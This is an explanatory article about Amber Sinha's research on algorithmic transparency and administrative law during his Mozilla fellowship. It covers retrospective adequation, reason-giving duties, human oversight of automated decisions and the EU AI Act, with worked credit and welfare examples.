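# Amber Sinha's Work on Algorithmic Transparency as a Mozilla Senior Fellow

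## Amber Sinha, the Mozilla fellowship and the problem of opaque algorithms

Amber Sinha is an Indian lawyer and researcher who works on how the law should deal with digital technology. From 2022 to 2024 he was a Senior Fellow in Trustworthy AI at the Mozilla Foundation, the non-profit organisation behind the Firefox browser. He worked there on algorithmic transparency, which means making an automated system's workings or decisions known to someone who can use that knowledge. A bank that scores loan applicants by computer may be unable to explain a rejection, and a welfare office that uses software to decide who keeps a benefit may be unable to explain why someone lost it. Sinha asks how much such a system must reveal, to whom, and when.

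Sinha looks for the answer in administrative law, which limits public bodies and holds them to account when they use delegated power. In *A Public Administration Route to Algorithmic Transparency I*, he argued that legislators delegate decisions to officials whose reasoning outsiders can barely see, much as people now delegate decisions to machines. Lawyers have long experience of dealing with such officials, so he thinks it would be wasteful to ignore that experience when dealing with machines.

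### Career

Sinha studied law and humanities at the National Law School of India University in Bangalore. According to his author page at Rupa Publications, he worked as a corporate lawyer before turning to public policy, and he has taught at his old law school and at Christ University, also in Bangalore.

Sinha spent most of his policy career at the Centre for Internet and Society (CIS), a non-profit research organisation in Bangalore. He ran programmes there on privacy, digital identity, big data and AI, then led the organisation as Executive Director until June 2022. His writings listed on the CIS staff page, *Amber Sinha*, include work on the appropriate use of digital identity (2019), Kenya's Huduma Namba identity programme (2020) and police use of sentiment analysis, software that infers attitudes or emotions from text. The policing study is subtitled "An analysis of scrutability for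 juridical purposes", a topic close to the question he later took to Mozilla.

His first book, *The Networked Public* (2019), deals with social media and democratic politics. In 2021 he published an essay at CIS arguing that the law needs a new metaphor for social media to replace the public square, the "dumb conduit" and the gatekeeper.

After CIS, he was Director of Research at the Pollicy Data Institute in Uganda, part of a feminist technology collective. He is also a contributing editor at Tech Policy Press, an online publication on technology and democracy. In May 2025, European Digital Rights (EDRi), a Brussels-based network of digital rights organisations, named him its next Executive Director. EDRi's *Welcoming our new Executive Director Amber Sinha* (2025) lists his start date as the last quarter of that year. EDRi's *Our Team* describes his current role as leading the network's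 strategy and fundraising and representing it in public.

The Mozilla Foundation, EDRi, Tech Policy Press and the OECD all say in their biographies of Sinha that the Supreme Court of India has cited his research, but none of them names the judgment or the work. The obvious candidate is *Puttaswamy*, the 2017 case in which nine judges recognised a fundamental right to privacy. However, the Centre for Internet and Society's *Fundamental Right to Privacy* credits the citations in that judgment to essays by Ashna Ashesh, Vidushi Marda and Bhairav Acharya. Sinha's three-part essay on *Puttaswamy* analyses the ruling, so the judges cannot have relied on it. The court may have cited him in another case, but for now the biographies are the only support for the claim.

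### The fellowship

Mozilla announced Sinha's fellowship on 1 March 2022. He was one of six people in its first cohort of Senior Fellows in Trustworthy AI, with terms of up to two years; a seventh fellow, Brandi Geurkink, joined at the same time to work on policy. The projects that the Mozilla Foundation described in its announcement ranged widely:

- Abeba Birhane, a cognitive scientist, was to audit the large datasets on which developers train AI models.
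- Apryl Williams was to study dating platforms whose algorithms sort people by race.
- Bogdana Rakova, an engineer, was to explore computational contracts between people and consumer technology companies.
- Lori Regattieri was to examine the role of AI in the climate crisis.
- Neema Iyer, the founder of Pollicy, was to write guidance for organisations that want to pool and look after their own data.

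Sinha's project was the one aimed most directly at regulators.

Mozilla (2020) set out its idea of "trustworthy AI" in a white paper, *Creating Trustworthy AI*, published that December. It used the phrase to mean consumer technology that "considers accountability, agency, and individual and collective well-being", a definition the Mozilla Foundation later quoted in a review of its fellowships. The paper's four medium-term goals were for developers to adopt trustworthy methods, early adopters to take up the resulting products, consumers to demand them, and governments to use new and existing laws to the same end. Sinha's work falls under the legal goal, but the fit is slightly imperfect because Mozilla was thinking of consumer products, while administrative law developed around the state. In the last of his three Mozilla essays, Sinha tries to apply the principles of administrative law to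 private companies.

According to the announcement, Sinha was to research "post facto adequation" and propose a regulatory framework around it. The term roughly means checking, after a machine has made a decision, whether anyone can adequately justify it. According to Mozilla's later profile of him, he was writing an open-access publication on post facto adequation as a regulatory tool, drawing on due process standards and the views of experts in South Asia. The profile gives the research project's name as "Knowing Without Seeing" and its aim as putting comprehension ahead of mere access to information.

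The publication does not seem to have appeared. The Mozilla Foundation's profile, *Amber Sinha*, still describes him as writing it, although the fellowship ended in 2024. The only research it lists is three essays from early 2024 on the administrative law route to transparency. *Knowing without Seeing*, a directory entry in the Civic Tech Field Guide, describes the project but lists no output from it, so judging the proposal means piecing it together from the essays and an earlier policy brief. That brief, Radhakrishnan and Sinha's *Towards Algorithmic Transparency* (2020), used the idea under the name "retrospective adequation" when both were working with CIS. Google and Facebook supported the brief, which is relevant because it recommends when to regulate algorithms.

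His other publications as a fellow include a policy proposal on the EU's AI Act and a co-authored book chapter on group data rights, both mentioned in a September 2023 Mozilla Foundation review of the programme. The chapter addresses a gap in discrimination law. Automated systems sort people into groups, some of which match no legally protected category. In a hypothetical case, a lender's model might give a lower score to everyone who fills in forms after midnight. Members of such a group do not know that they belong to it and have no law to invoke, so Sinha and his co-authors want the system's operator to explain how the system classifies people.

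### Where opacity comes from

In the first of his 2024 essays for the Mozilla Foundation, Sinha called opacity the common denominator of AI systems. He also dismissed the fear of human extinction from AI as exaggerated and a distraction from more ordinary dangers. His case for transparency does not depend on that view, because an applicant rejected by a bank needs a reason however capable the software is.

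Drawing on the scholars Jenna Burrell, Andrew Selbst and Solon Barocas, Radhakrishnan and Sinha trace the opacity of machine learning, the branch of AI in which a system derives its rules from data instead of receiving them from a programmer, to three sources. One is secrecy. The owner of a system withholds information it could disclose, often by calling it a trade secret. The brief recounts a 2015 experiment in which Amit Datta and colleagues built a tool called AdFisher, which visited web pages on a chosen interest and then recorded the advertisements Google displayed. In some cases the advertisements changed significantly, but Google's Ad Settings page, where users are supposed to see their profile, showed nothing to account for the change, and the researchers could not determine the cause from outside.

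Algorithms are also opaque because reading a model takes skill. Even if a company publishes everything, most people may still not understand it. Sinha's essay compares this to financial reports, which most citizens cannot read and which experts interpret for them.

The model itself is the hardest source of opacity to remove. Linear regression, which finds straight-line relationships between variables, produces a formula that a person can read. Deep learning passes data through many layers of adjustable numbers, and even a model's designers often cannot follow how it produced a given output. Radhakrishnan and Sinha regard this as a trade-off in which the readable methods tend to perform worse.

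Researchers disagree about how much algorithmic opacity comes from the models themselves and how much from their owners' secrecy. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) argues that technical opacity is often overstated, because an owner can disclose substantial information about even the most opaque algorithm, and it focuses on opacity that owners create on purpose. This is a fair warning against accepting "nobody understands it" as an excuse, since a company that cannot trace a single decision through its model can still say what data it used and how often the model errs. But these facts describe the system in general, and a rejected applicant who learns the error rate still does not know whether her rejection was an error. Sinha's project is about this gap between disclosure and comprehension. Others at Mozilla were working on it too. In *AI Transparency in Practice*,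 Molavi Vasse'i and McCrosky (2023) defined meaningful transparency as useful and actionable information, tailored to the literacy and needs of the people who receive it.

### Inscrutable and non-intuitive models

Radhakrishnan and Sinha borrow two terms from Selbst and Barocas to distinguish two ways a model can be hard to understand. A model is inscrutable when its rules are so numerous and tangled that a person who can inspect all of it still cannot work out how it turns inputs into outputs. It is non-intuitive when a person can follow the rule but cannot say why it should hold.

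Their example of non-intuitiveness is a medical one. Rich Caruana and colleagues (2015) studied a model trained to predict how patients with pneumonia would fare. The model predicted better outcomes for patients who also had asthma, the reverse of what any doctor would expect. People with asthma watch their breathing, so they tended to notice the symptoms of pneumonia early, and hospitals treated them as high-risk cases and saw them faster. The quick care improved their outcomes, but the model had no information about that care, so it linked the improvement to asthma.

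The pattern in the data was real, but a hospital would be mistaken to rely on the model to decide who could safely wait. Doing so would send asthma patients to the back of the queue and deny them the treatment that had made them look safe.

A doctor can object to the rule "asthma lowers risk" because it is easy to read, but she would not see the same association if it were buried in a large neural network. So the two defects can compound each other. The example also shows a limit of disclosure, since the explanation for the asthma result came from people who knew how hospitals work, and full access to the model would not have provided it.

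### Kinds of explanation

Researchers sort explanations of a model by scope and by timing. *Explaining the Unexplainable*, in UXPA Magazine, gives the usual definitions for scope. A local explanation accounts for a single prediction, and a global explanation accounts for all predictions or for the model's decision process as a whole. The article also describes cohort explanations, which fall between the two because they cover a subset of predictions. These come closest to what Sinha calls for in the chapter on group rights.

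A developer can give an ante-hoc explanation before deployment because the model is simple enough to read, whereas a post-hoc explanation comes afterwards, for a model that is too complex to read. Radhakrishnan and Sinha call the first approach "ex ante" and list ways to achieve it, such as using fewer variables or limiting the size of a decision tree (a model structured as a branching series of questions).

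Credit scoring shows how these fit together. Suppose a lender gives two points for every thousand of yearly income, takes away three for every missed payment, and approves anyone with 60 points or more:

score = 2 × income (in thousands) − 3 × missed payments

The formula is a global explanation, and an ante-hoc one, since the lender can publish it before the first application arrives. An applicant with an income of 35,000 and four missed payments scores 70 − 12 = 58, and the lender turns her down. For a local explanation, the lender can compare her with an ideal applicant, say one who earns 50,000 and has never missed a payment. Compared with that ideal, her lower income lowers her score by 30 points and her missed payments lower it by 12, so income is the principal reason.

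In the United States, two federal statutes, the Fair Credit Reporting Act and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, require lenders to give "reason codes" when they refuse credit, such as "income insufficient for amount of credit requested". Radhakrishnan and Sinha describe how a creditor can generate these codes automatically by ranking the variables on which an application falls furthest short of the ideal. The method works best under what they call a monotonicity constraint, where increasing an input always moves the score in the same direction. Without it, an applicant who is told to earn more might do so and get a worse score.

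Even in this toy case, the reason code is incomplete. With one fewer missed payment, the applicant would have scored 61 points and been approved, but the code lists only income. It is accurate, but of limited use to her if she wants to know what to do next.

Post-hoc explanation is for models that have no such formula. Radhakrishnan and Sinha describe a test of two high-performing image models that could both identify horses in a library of photographs. Researchers found that one relied on the features of the animal, while the other relied on a few pixels in the bottom left corner of each picture, where the horse photographs had a copyright tag. The second model's accuracy did not reveal this, and it would presumably have failed on photographs of horses without the tag.

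Post-hoc methods let developers explain a model without giving up performance. But many of them approximate the model in a simpler form, so an explanation can be clear and still misdescribe what the model did. Radhakrishnan and Sinha add that developers who leave explanation until afterwards may not have thought about the model's effects on people while designing it. They recommend using both approaches together.

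## Deciding which systems must be transparent, to whom and when

Sinha asks for different levels of transparency from different systems. At CIS he looked for a way to separate the systems that need close attention from those a regulator can mostly leave alone. In *AI in India*, Sinha, Hickok and Basu (2018) proposed three criteria: whether a system models human behaviour, how much harm a mistake could do, and who its primary user is. They wanted stricter rules for predictive policing than for weather forecasts, and for a robot soldier that might shoot a civilian than for software that plans a student's lessons. They also wanted more caution when the user was a police officer or another agent of the state than when the user was a farmer getting weather alerts.

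Two years later Radhakrishnan and Sinha turned the criteria into questions and added a fourth, about whether a person can check the machine's decisions afterwards. (They date the earlier paper to 2017, but the published version is from September 2018 and discusses a bill from that August.) A yes to any of the four is a reason to demand more transparency. Other approaches use different criteria. Under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, the test is whether an automated decision uses personal data, while some researchers set thresholds only for public bodies.

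### The threshold questions

Radhakrishnan and Sinha first ask whether the people who use a system are also the people it can hurt. When a company runs sentiment analysis on reviews of its own products, any mistakes hurt the company, but when a university runs the same software on application essays, they hurt the applicants. Radhakrishnan and Sinha see a strong case for leaving a business alone when it risks only its own money.

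Radhakrishnan and Sinha's harder example is an app that helps Indian cotton farmers detect pests early. The app may need special scrutiny even though the farmer is both the user and the person at risk, because a farmer whose crop fails after bad advice usually has little money or political influence and no lawyer. They therefore want regulators to consider whether users have any real power over the tools they use. The 2018 paper had used a farmer with a phone as its example of a user who needed less protection. The new approach is fairer but harder to apply, because regulators must judge users' social position as well as identify them.

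Radhakrishnan and Sinha also treat a system as riskier if it models human behaviour, because it will probably lead to decisions about people and often assesses them as members of a group. Their example comes from Virginia Eubanks's book *Automating Inequality* (2018), which describes how Indiana automated its welfare system to cut costs by moving people off benefits. Nobody set out to model behaviour, but Radhakrishnan and Sinha argue that the system ended up modelling what it meant to be poor in Indiana. This stretches the idea of modelling behaviour a long way. If a system counts as modelling behaviour because of what it does to people, asking whether it models behaviour is hardly different from asking whether it causes harm.

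They want regulators to assess the likelihood and severity of harm separately, because people often defend a risky system by pointing out that it rarely fails. An aircraft's autopilot rarely fails, but a failure can kill everyone on board. For tools aimed at the poor, they borrow two tests from Eubanks: whether the tool gives poor people more control over their lives, and whether anyone would tolerate it if it were aimed at people who were not poor. If there is too little evidence to judge the harm, they would apply the stricter rule until there is more, which gives whoever deploys the system a reason to produce that evidence.

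Because one yes is enough, almost any system that decides something important about a stranger will meet the threshold. The questions would be more useful for ranking systems than for dividing them into two groups, but Radhakrishnan and Sinha do not say how much weight each answer should carry.

### Retrospective adequation

The fourth question is whether a system lacks any reliable means of "retrospective adequation", the idea Sinha later took to Mozilla as "post facto adequation". Neither Mozilla's announcement nor its profile of him defines the term. The 2020 brief comes closest to a definition. Radhakrishnan and Sinha write that a system whose inferences are opaque must supply enough information about the model and the data for a human supervisor to "apply analog modes of analysis" and reach an independent assessment. In other words, a person must be able to judge the same case by ordinary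 means.

When a platform's software flags a post as hate speech, a moderator can decide whether a takedown is justified by reading the post in context and applying the legal standard. She does not need to know which words triggered the software. Her check is retrospective in that it follows the software's inference, but it can still happen before the post is removed. Radhakrishnan and Sinha suggest that developers of opaque systems design them so that the machine flags relevant information and a person assesses it.

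They contrast this with the GDPR's "right to explanation", which they read as mainly entitling people to the general logic of a system, and this may not help anyone challenge a particular unjust decision. Their own standard comes from administrative law, which requires public bodies to record justifications for their decisions. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Explanation and justification in partial view AI models* raises a related doubt about whether everyone needs, or could benefit from, an account of a complex model's mathematical parameters.

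The idea suits hate speech because the moderator has the post in front of her. Predictions are harder to check. A loan officer who reviews a forecast of default can confirm the applicant's income and correct errors in the file, but the default has not happened yet. If the model is valuable because it finds patterns that experts miss, either could be wrong when the officer disagrees with the model, and the officer has no obvious way to tell which.

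Reviewing cases one at a time also misses abuse that the software never flags. If moderation software detects abuse of one group but not of another, every takedown might be upheld on review even though the overall pattern is unfair.

Radhakrishnan and Sinha leave the term underdefined. They do not say whether the reviewer may work for the company that runs the system, whether every decision needs a review, or how far a reviewer may disagree with a decision and still call it adequate. Sinha and colleagues come closer to answering the first two questions in the 2018 paper. They wanted an independent oversight body to be able to judge a system's fairness when someone challenges its impact, and they warned that too much review could bring back the bureaucracy that the software was supposed to remove. A regulator would have to settle these questions before writing a rule.

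Radhakrishnan and Sinha describe only one system as having reliable means of adequation, and it moderates online content, which is the business of the brief's funders, Google and Facebook. There is no sign that the companies influenced the choice of example, and the recommendations are not lenient toward them.

### Audits, readable models and bans

Radhakrishnan and Sinha recommend audits for every AI application in use, whatever the answers to the four questions. In the audits they describe, the auditor treats the algorithm as a black box and compares its inputs with its outputs. A project at Princeton University, for example, built software robots that imitate people of different classes, genders and races to see how job sites and search engines treat them. The brief calls audits necessary but insufficient, because an outside audit can reveal a difference in treatment without revealing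 its cause, as happened with AdFisher, and because companies often use trade secrets to keep auditors away from the code.

If a developer lacks the resources to provide both a readable model and explanations afterwards, the authors say it should build the readable model. They also discuss interactive tools such as the College Scorecard, a United States government website launched in 2015, where students compare colleges on the factors that matter to them, such as cost or debt. They strongly recommend such tools only where the user is also the person affected. Letting an admissions officer experiment with the settings of an essay-scoring system would not help the applicants.

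Their most drastic remedy is to ban a black-box system. They recommend this when people will make decisions based on its predictions, no human can reliably check those predictions, and there is no clear evidence that anyone could build an adequately transparent version. Their example of a black box is COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica compared COMPAS scores with what defendants later did and found, without seeing inside the model, that black defendants who did not reoffend were about twice as likely as white ones to have been labelled high-risk. So the example supports audits at least as well as it supports a ban.

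A ban is also hard to defend if the opaque model makes fewer mistakes. Radhakrishnan and Sinha accept that readable models often perform worse, and some people would prefer a more accurate decision to one a supervisor can follow. The brief does not explain how a regulator should weigh accuracy against readability.

### The four design choices

In his first Mozilla essay, published on 31 January 2024, Sinha discussed how to design disclosures once a regulator has decided that a system needs more transparency.

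He opens it by dismissing extinction fears as a distraction from everyday dangers. He mentions a survey of more than 700 academics, half of whom reportedly put the chance of extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment from AI at 10 percent or more. He thinks people who voice such fears, like those who hype AI, ascribe sentient, superhuman abilities to what are essentially statistical models. He is right that warnings about extinction do not help a person who has lost a benefit because of a faulty score, but a regulator can address both concerns. Calling a system a statistical model also does not establish the limits of what it can do. A capable system could cause a catastrophe without being sentient, by pursuing a badly chosen goal or obeying a malicious user. AI systems have become much more capable since he wrote, and they do more without supervision, so his dismissal is less convincing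 now than it was in early 2024.

The rest of the essay takes four questions from public administration, starting with why anyone seeks transparency. Sinha uses the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre's distinction between primary virtues, which relate to the goals people pursue, and secondary virtues, which concern how they pursue them. He places transparency somewhere between the two. This matters because if transparency were purely a means to other ends, anyone who wanted a disclosure would have to show each time that it would serve some policy goal. Sinha prefers to presume that more public information is better than less, all else being equal. His view had changed slightly since 2020, when he and Radhakrishnan called transparency an instrumental value.

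Sinha describes a scale from full secrecy to complete disclosure and says that complete disclosure is almost never desirable. He calls handing over an existing document, as most freedom of information laws require, the "laziest approach". Often an institution has to create something new, such as a risk assessment or a statement of reasons. He would decide what to disclose by asking what the institution can produce at reasonable cost that lets the intended recipient achieve the purpose of the disclosure.

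The timing of a disclosure depends mostly on what triggers it. Companies publish accounts every quarter. Agencies publish impact assessments and draft rules before they decide, so that the public can influence the result. Disclosure can also follow a citizen's request or a lawsuit, in which each side must share evidence with the other. Some disclosures have to wait. For example, the police can tell a suspect about surveillance only after it ends.

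Sinha also asks how long information should stay public, but he thinks this matters less now that digital publication is cheap. It may matter more for AI, because developers keep changing their models and someone who challenges a decision a year later needs the version that made it. The 2020 brief mentions cryptographic commitments, which could help. A developer commits to the source code at a given moment without revealing it, and can later prove to an investigator that the code has not changed, though the proof would not make the code easier to understand.

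Sinha's last question is who receives the information. Freedom of information laws serve everyone, whereas some rules require disclosure only to the companies they regulate. Whoever prepares a disclosure should write for a particular reader and know what that reader needs. Kemper and Kolkman (2018), in *Transparent to whom*, likewise argue that algorithmic accountability requires a critical audience. Developers do not seem to write for such an audience. Molavi Vasse'i and McCrosky surveyed 52 people who build AI systems and interviewed seven others, and found that they focused more on accuracy and debugging than on helping the people affected understand decisions. The sample is small, and only 19 people finished the survey, but all of them worked on transparency, so other developers probably do even less to help the people affected.

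Sinha concludes that regulators should rely on approaches to transparency "that have served us well". In *Transparency's AI Problem*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Bloch-Wehba (2021) doubts that American freedom of information law has worked well enough. Under that law, governments release information on request instead of informing the public from the start, and the law works poorly when governments hand work to private companies. Sinha himself thinks that releasing existing documents is a lazy approach, so only the criticism about private companies applies to him. If a vendor keeps the relevant information, a public body may be unable to explain a decision. Bloch-Wehba argues for placing transparency duties directly on vendors.

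### Knowing without seeing

The name of Sinha's research project, "Knowing Without Seeing", appears to invert the title of a well-known critique of transparency, *Seeing without knowing*. In it, Ananny and Crawford (2018) list ten limitations of transparency and challenge the assumption that a person who can see inside a system can understand it and hold it to account. An organisation can comply with a demand for records by printing hundreds of reams of paper, so that nobody finds the page that matters. Google's engineers had complete access to the company's photo software and still could not say exactly why it had labelled black people as gorillas. Even people who understand what they see may be unable to change it, and exposure has little effect on a company that does not mind the embarrassment.

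Ananny and Crawford would look across a system instead of inside it. They count the people and institutions around an algorithm as part of the system, along with the code, so they would want to know who acts on a score and who can overrule it.

Sinha accepts much of this. Retrospective adequation does not require seeing inside the model, so it avoids the problem Google's engineers had. To address the problem of reams of paper, he insists that disclosure be tailored to its reader, though this is in some tension with his presumption that more information is better than less. The two sides also nearly agree on bans, since Ananny and Crawford suggest asking whether some systems that nobody understands should exist at all.

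His answer is weaker on the reviewer's power to reverse a decision, which neither the brief's definition of adequation nor the four design choices provides. A moderator who sees that a takedown was wrong can help the user only if the moderator can also restore the post.

### An invented welfare case

The case below is hypothetical, but India has real systems like it. One of them, Samagra Vedika in the state of Telangana, used automated verification that cut people off from food (Rebelo, 2025, *How to hold algorithms accountable in India*).

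A hypothetical state gives subsidised food to a million poor households. Its welfare office buys a model that estimates each household's income from vehicle and electricity records. It then cancels the ration cards of the 20,000 households whose estimated income is too high to qualify. One in ten of those cancellations is a mistake.

The answer to the first question is yes, because the office uses the model and the households suffer from its errors. The model estimates income, not behaviour, but Radhakrishnan and Sinha would probably treat it as they treat Indiana's system. On harm, the office could truthfully say that the model wrongly cuts off only 0.2 percent of households, but that still leaves 2,000 families without food.

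The answer to the fourth question depends on how the office uses the model. If the model produces only a score and the office cancels cards automatically, nobody can check the decision. If it shows an official the record behind each flag, such as a car registered in the family's name, the official can ask about the car and learn that the family sold it two years ago.

Sinha's design choices then help the office decide what to tell people. The main purpose is to let families correct mistakes before they go hungry, so each family needs to know which record counted against it and what the income limit is. The source code would not help them. The notice should arrive before the cancellation, in a language the family reads, and name someone who can stop it. An auditor needs different information at regular intervals, such as how often officials overturn the flags in each district.

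All this depends on the vendor releasing the matched records. If it refuses, the official has only a score to rely on, and Radhakrishnan and Sinha would recommend banning the system unless someone could show that a more transparent version was possible.

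## Giving reasons and keeping a human in charge

If the vendor in the welfare case releases its records, the official can see why the model flagged a family, but Sinha's design choices do not require her to tell the family or change the decision. He looks for those obligations in the second and third of his Mozilla Foundation essays, both from February 2024. The second essay covers public bodies and private bodies that carry out public functions. The third extends the argument to ordinary companies through the EU's AI Act.

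### Why officials must give reasons

Common law judges were long reluctant to make officials explain their decisions. Sinha describes an army officer with no legal training who became governor of a Caribbean island and asked the English judge Lord Mansfield how to decide cases. Mansfield advised him never to give reasons, because his judgments would probably be right but his reasons would certainly be wrong. English courts later based a duty to give reasons on the doctrine of fairness. The House of Lords held that fairness sometimes requires reasons, and in another case the court held that an aberrant decision may also call for them.

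In the case law, Sinha finds two kinds of justification for the duty to give reasons. The practical one is that officials decide more accurately when they have to write their reasons down, courts can hardly review a decision without reasons, and the public can see that officials are applying the law consistently. The other is respect for the person, who needs to understand why the state has used its power against her. If a model made fewer mistakes than any official, accuracy would be a weak argument for explaining its decisions, but the person it turned down would still deserve a reason.

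The reasons must also be good enough for a reader to see how the decision-maker resolved the main disputed points, without serious doubt about whether it got the law wrong. Lawyers call an official decision that states its reasons a speaking order. Sinha argues that an official who relies on an opaque algorithm can write one only if the system gives her enough information to verify its inferences herself.

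Sinha says in a note that most of his cases are British, but he thinks they have parallels in other common law countries. The parallel with India is only partial. Joshi writes in *Automated Administration* that Indian law has no general duty to give reasons, although some decisions require reasons that connect the relevant facts to the outcome. He cites *Gurdial Singh Fiji* (1979), in which a selection committee had passed over a civil servant as "not found suitable". The Supreme Court held that this was a conclusion, not a reason. By the same logic, an Indian official who has to give reasons could not simply write "high risk score". Joshi also cites *Kranti Associates* (2010), in which the court said that "rubber-stamp reasons" do not count either.

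### What a decision may rest on

A public body can also act unlawfully by considering irrelevant things. Sinha's example is the sentencing of two boys who murdered two-year-old James Bulger when they were ten. The Home Secretary set them a 15-year term after considering public petitions. The court overturned his decision, holding that the petitions were irrelevant because they were worthless as evidence of public opinion on the sentence.

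A statute may require an authority to weigh certain factors and leave it free to weigh others. Judges decide which factors are legally relevant, but they mostly let the authority decide how much each one counts. This rule is a poor fit for machine learning, because a model's output depends mostly on the weights it gives each factor. Suppose a welfare model uses only income and electricity consumption, both lawful factors, but gives electricity nine times the influence. It would pass a test of relevance and still cut off poor families who run medical equipment at home. To intervene, a court would have to find the result irrational, which is much harder to establish than irrelevance. Sharma, in *The Ghost in the Administrative Machine*, argues that the irrationality test, which Indian courts took from English law, assumes a line of human reasoning that a judge can follow, while a model works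 by correlation.

Sinha wants the factors behind a decision to be discernible and to have some causal connection with it. Joshi shows why this could matter in India, where the national health insurance scheme for poor households uses machine learning to flag suspicious claims. The authorities have not published what the system considers. Joshi imagines it using people's social media behaviour, which has little to do with whether they commit insurance fraud, or inferring from past data that people with certain disabilities commit more fraud. A court might reject either factor, but a patient whose claim fails cannot object to a factor she does not know about.

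### From legal duties to design

Sinha turns these rules into requirements for the people who build and buy software. If a model is readable, the public body can require the supplier by contract to explain it before anyone uses it. If a model is opaque, the explanation comes when someone asks for its general logic or for the justification of a particular decision.

For individual decisions, Sinha points to a method by Guestrin and colleagues that uses a simple linear formula to approximate how a model behaves around a single case. On one dataset they examined, a model had scored well in testing but relied on features that would not predict well on other data. The formula can list such features, but only someone who knows the subject can see that they are irrelevant. He therefore wants a person with that knowledge to check each decision and reject it if it rests on arbitrary or irrelevant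 factors.

Sinha therefore recommends that a public agency delegate its discretion to an algorithm only if the system can meet clear transparency goals, defined by the duty to give reasons. For opaque systems, he repeats the 2020 brief's proposal that the machine flag information for a person to assess. He adds that this information might include the input data, the type of model and the factors that probably influenced the result. The person must also check that those factors are relevant. For companies, Sinha keeps the requirement to flag information and adds that high-risk systems need a human supervisor who can independently verify the systems' decisions.

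### Whether the explanation is true

An opaque model with a post-hoc explanation can have the same problem as Mansfield's governor, who had good judgment but gave bad reasons. Busuioc, Curtin and Almada (2022) point out in *Reclaiming transparency* that the simpler model that produces such an explanation often uses different input features from the original model.

An explanation that is accurate for an applicant's current situation can still mislead her about what she needs to change. Suppose an opaque lending model gives 50 points to an applicant who earns 35,000, and the pass mark is 60. Around her income, every extra thousand adds two points, so a linear explanation implies that she would pass at 40,000. But income above 38,000 adds no further points, so at 40,000 she would score only 56.

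This is a smaller problem for the duty to give reasons than for the rule on relevant considerations. Human officials rationalise too, and a court judges the reasons they write down. If a reviewer examines the case herself and writes her own reasons, they can be adequate even if the model reached its result differently. But if the explanation leaves out a consideration such as the applicant's postcode, the reviewer may approve a decision that partly depends on it, and neither she nor a court will find out. The court in the Bulger case could overturn the sentence only because it knew about the petitions.

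Busuioc and colleagues also object to companies explaining their own models. They distinguish disclosure, where outsiders see the original material, from communication, where the secret's owner describes it to them. The company chooses what to say, has a stake in the answer and can keep the model secret, with no outside check on whether its explanation is accurate. They call this "understanding without seeing", which is very close to the name of Sinha's project, "Knowing Without Seeing".

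Busuioc and colleagues accept that most citizens would learn little from source code or training data, but journalists, researchers and regulators can study such material and raise the alarm on citizens' behalf. They answer the usual objection, that disclosure helps people game the system, with the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's point that gaming a well-designed system can serve its purpose. For example, a borrower who clears her overdraft to improve her credit rating also becomes a safer borrower.

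Their main example is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which a learning algorithm disproportionately flagged people with a migration background and officials wrongly accused families of fraud. Officials told people who challenged the system that they could not access its inputs, and reportedly justified decisions "because the algorithm said so". A proper duty to give reasons would rule out that answer. But, like reviewing takedowns one at a time, it would not have revealed the overall pattern.

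Sinha offers a partial reply in his third Mozilla Foundation essay, where he argues that audits can support the duty to give reasons by showing what a system does in its wider social setting. He had called for audits of every system in his 2020 brief. But he does not say who would check the information a provider gives the human reviewer. Busuioc and colleagues are right that someone outside the company needs access to the underlying material.

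### Whether the human is really in charge

Administrative law also requires officials to use the discretion they have, so they cannot blindly follow a policy or another person's instructions. Sinha extends this to "an algorithmic feed". He uses the legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt's phrase "judgmental atrophy" for what happens to people who defer to a machine for too long. Turning a case into data also loses information, so he wants supervisors trained to notice what the model did not take into account.

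There are good reasons to doubt that officials will exercise meaningful judgment over what software recommends. Joshi describes a 2015 programme in which India's election authorities compared voter rolls with Aadhaar, the national biometric identity database, and used software to remove duplicates. According to a petition in the Telangana High Court, this removed almost 2.7 million voters from the rolls in Telangana and 1.9 million in Andhra Pradesh. Joshi concludes from the numbers and the timetable that officials could not have exercised meaningful judgment and probably just accepted the software's results. At five minutes each, reviewing the Telangana deletions alone would have taken 225,000 hours, or a year's work for about 112 officials.

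Joshi calls this automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system instead of weighing the evidence against it. His example is inferred from workload, so it does not show how officials would behave with enough time. But time alone may not solve the problem. In the invented welfare office, an official who approved every flag would be right nine times out of ten, so her daily work would give her little reason to distrust the software.

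Courts may not look closely at what the human did. In *State v Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed the use of COMPAS scores partly because the sentencing court had considered them along with other factors and had not relied on them. Joshi notes that the Supreme Court never made clear how considering a score differs from relying on it. If the law requires only that a human be involved, an agency could comply by having someone click "approve".

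Sinha writes in a footnote that requiring a human in the loop raises serious questions about whether businesses that use AI to automate their work would remain viable. This concern about cost makes automation bias harder to solve, because a company under pressure to save money will want quick reviews, which are the least likely to catch mistakes.

Sharma, an advocate at the Punjab and Haryana High Court, proposes a stricter version for India. For each high-stakes system, the state would name an officer who could override it and who, rather than the vendor, would have to defend its decisions in court. If someone showed a pattern of exclusion or an unexplained refusal, courts would presume the decision was arbitrary unless the state proved otherwise. Choosing an opaque neural network when a readable decision tree would work could itself be unlawful. Sharma argues that judges could adopt all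 of this without new legislation. Sinha also wants supervisors to be able to override the machine, but an officer who must answer for its decisions in court has a stronger reason to do so.

Not everyone wants officials to have more discretion. When India's parliament provided for automated examination of draft tax assessments in 2020, the law's stated purpose was "to reduce the scope of discretion". A taxpayer who expects an official to be biased or corrupt may prefer an automated system. Sinha does not address this directly, although written reasons would give the taxpayer some protection against a bad official as well as a bad model.

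### Applying the duties to companies

Sinha concedes that his arguments for transparency in government do not hold for private companies, because a lender, for example, does not exercise power delegated by a legislature. He uses the AI Act to extend his case to private companies, because it regulates systems by risk and covers loan scoring and recruitment in the private sector.

Article 13 of the Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for people to interpret their output. Researchers disagree about what "interpretable" means, so Sinha proposes to define it by the duty to give reasons. He interprets the article as requiring information about individual outputs, well beyond a general account of the model. He uses the idea of administrative discretion to interpret Article 14, on human oversight. He likes that Article 14 describes what a supervisor must be able to do, such as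 spot anomalies and override the system, without prescribing a technique.

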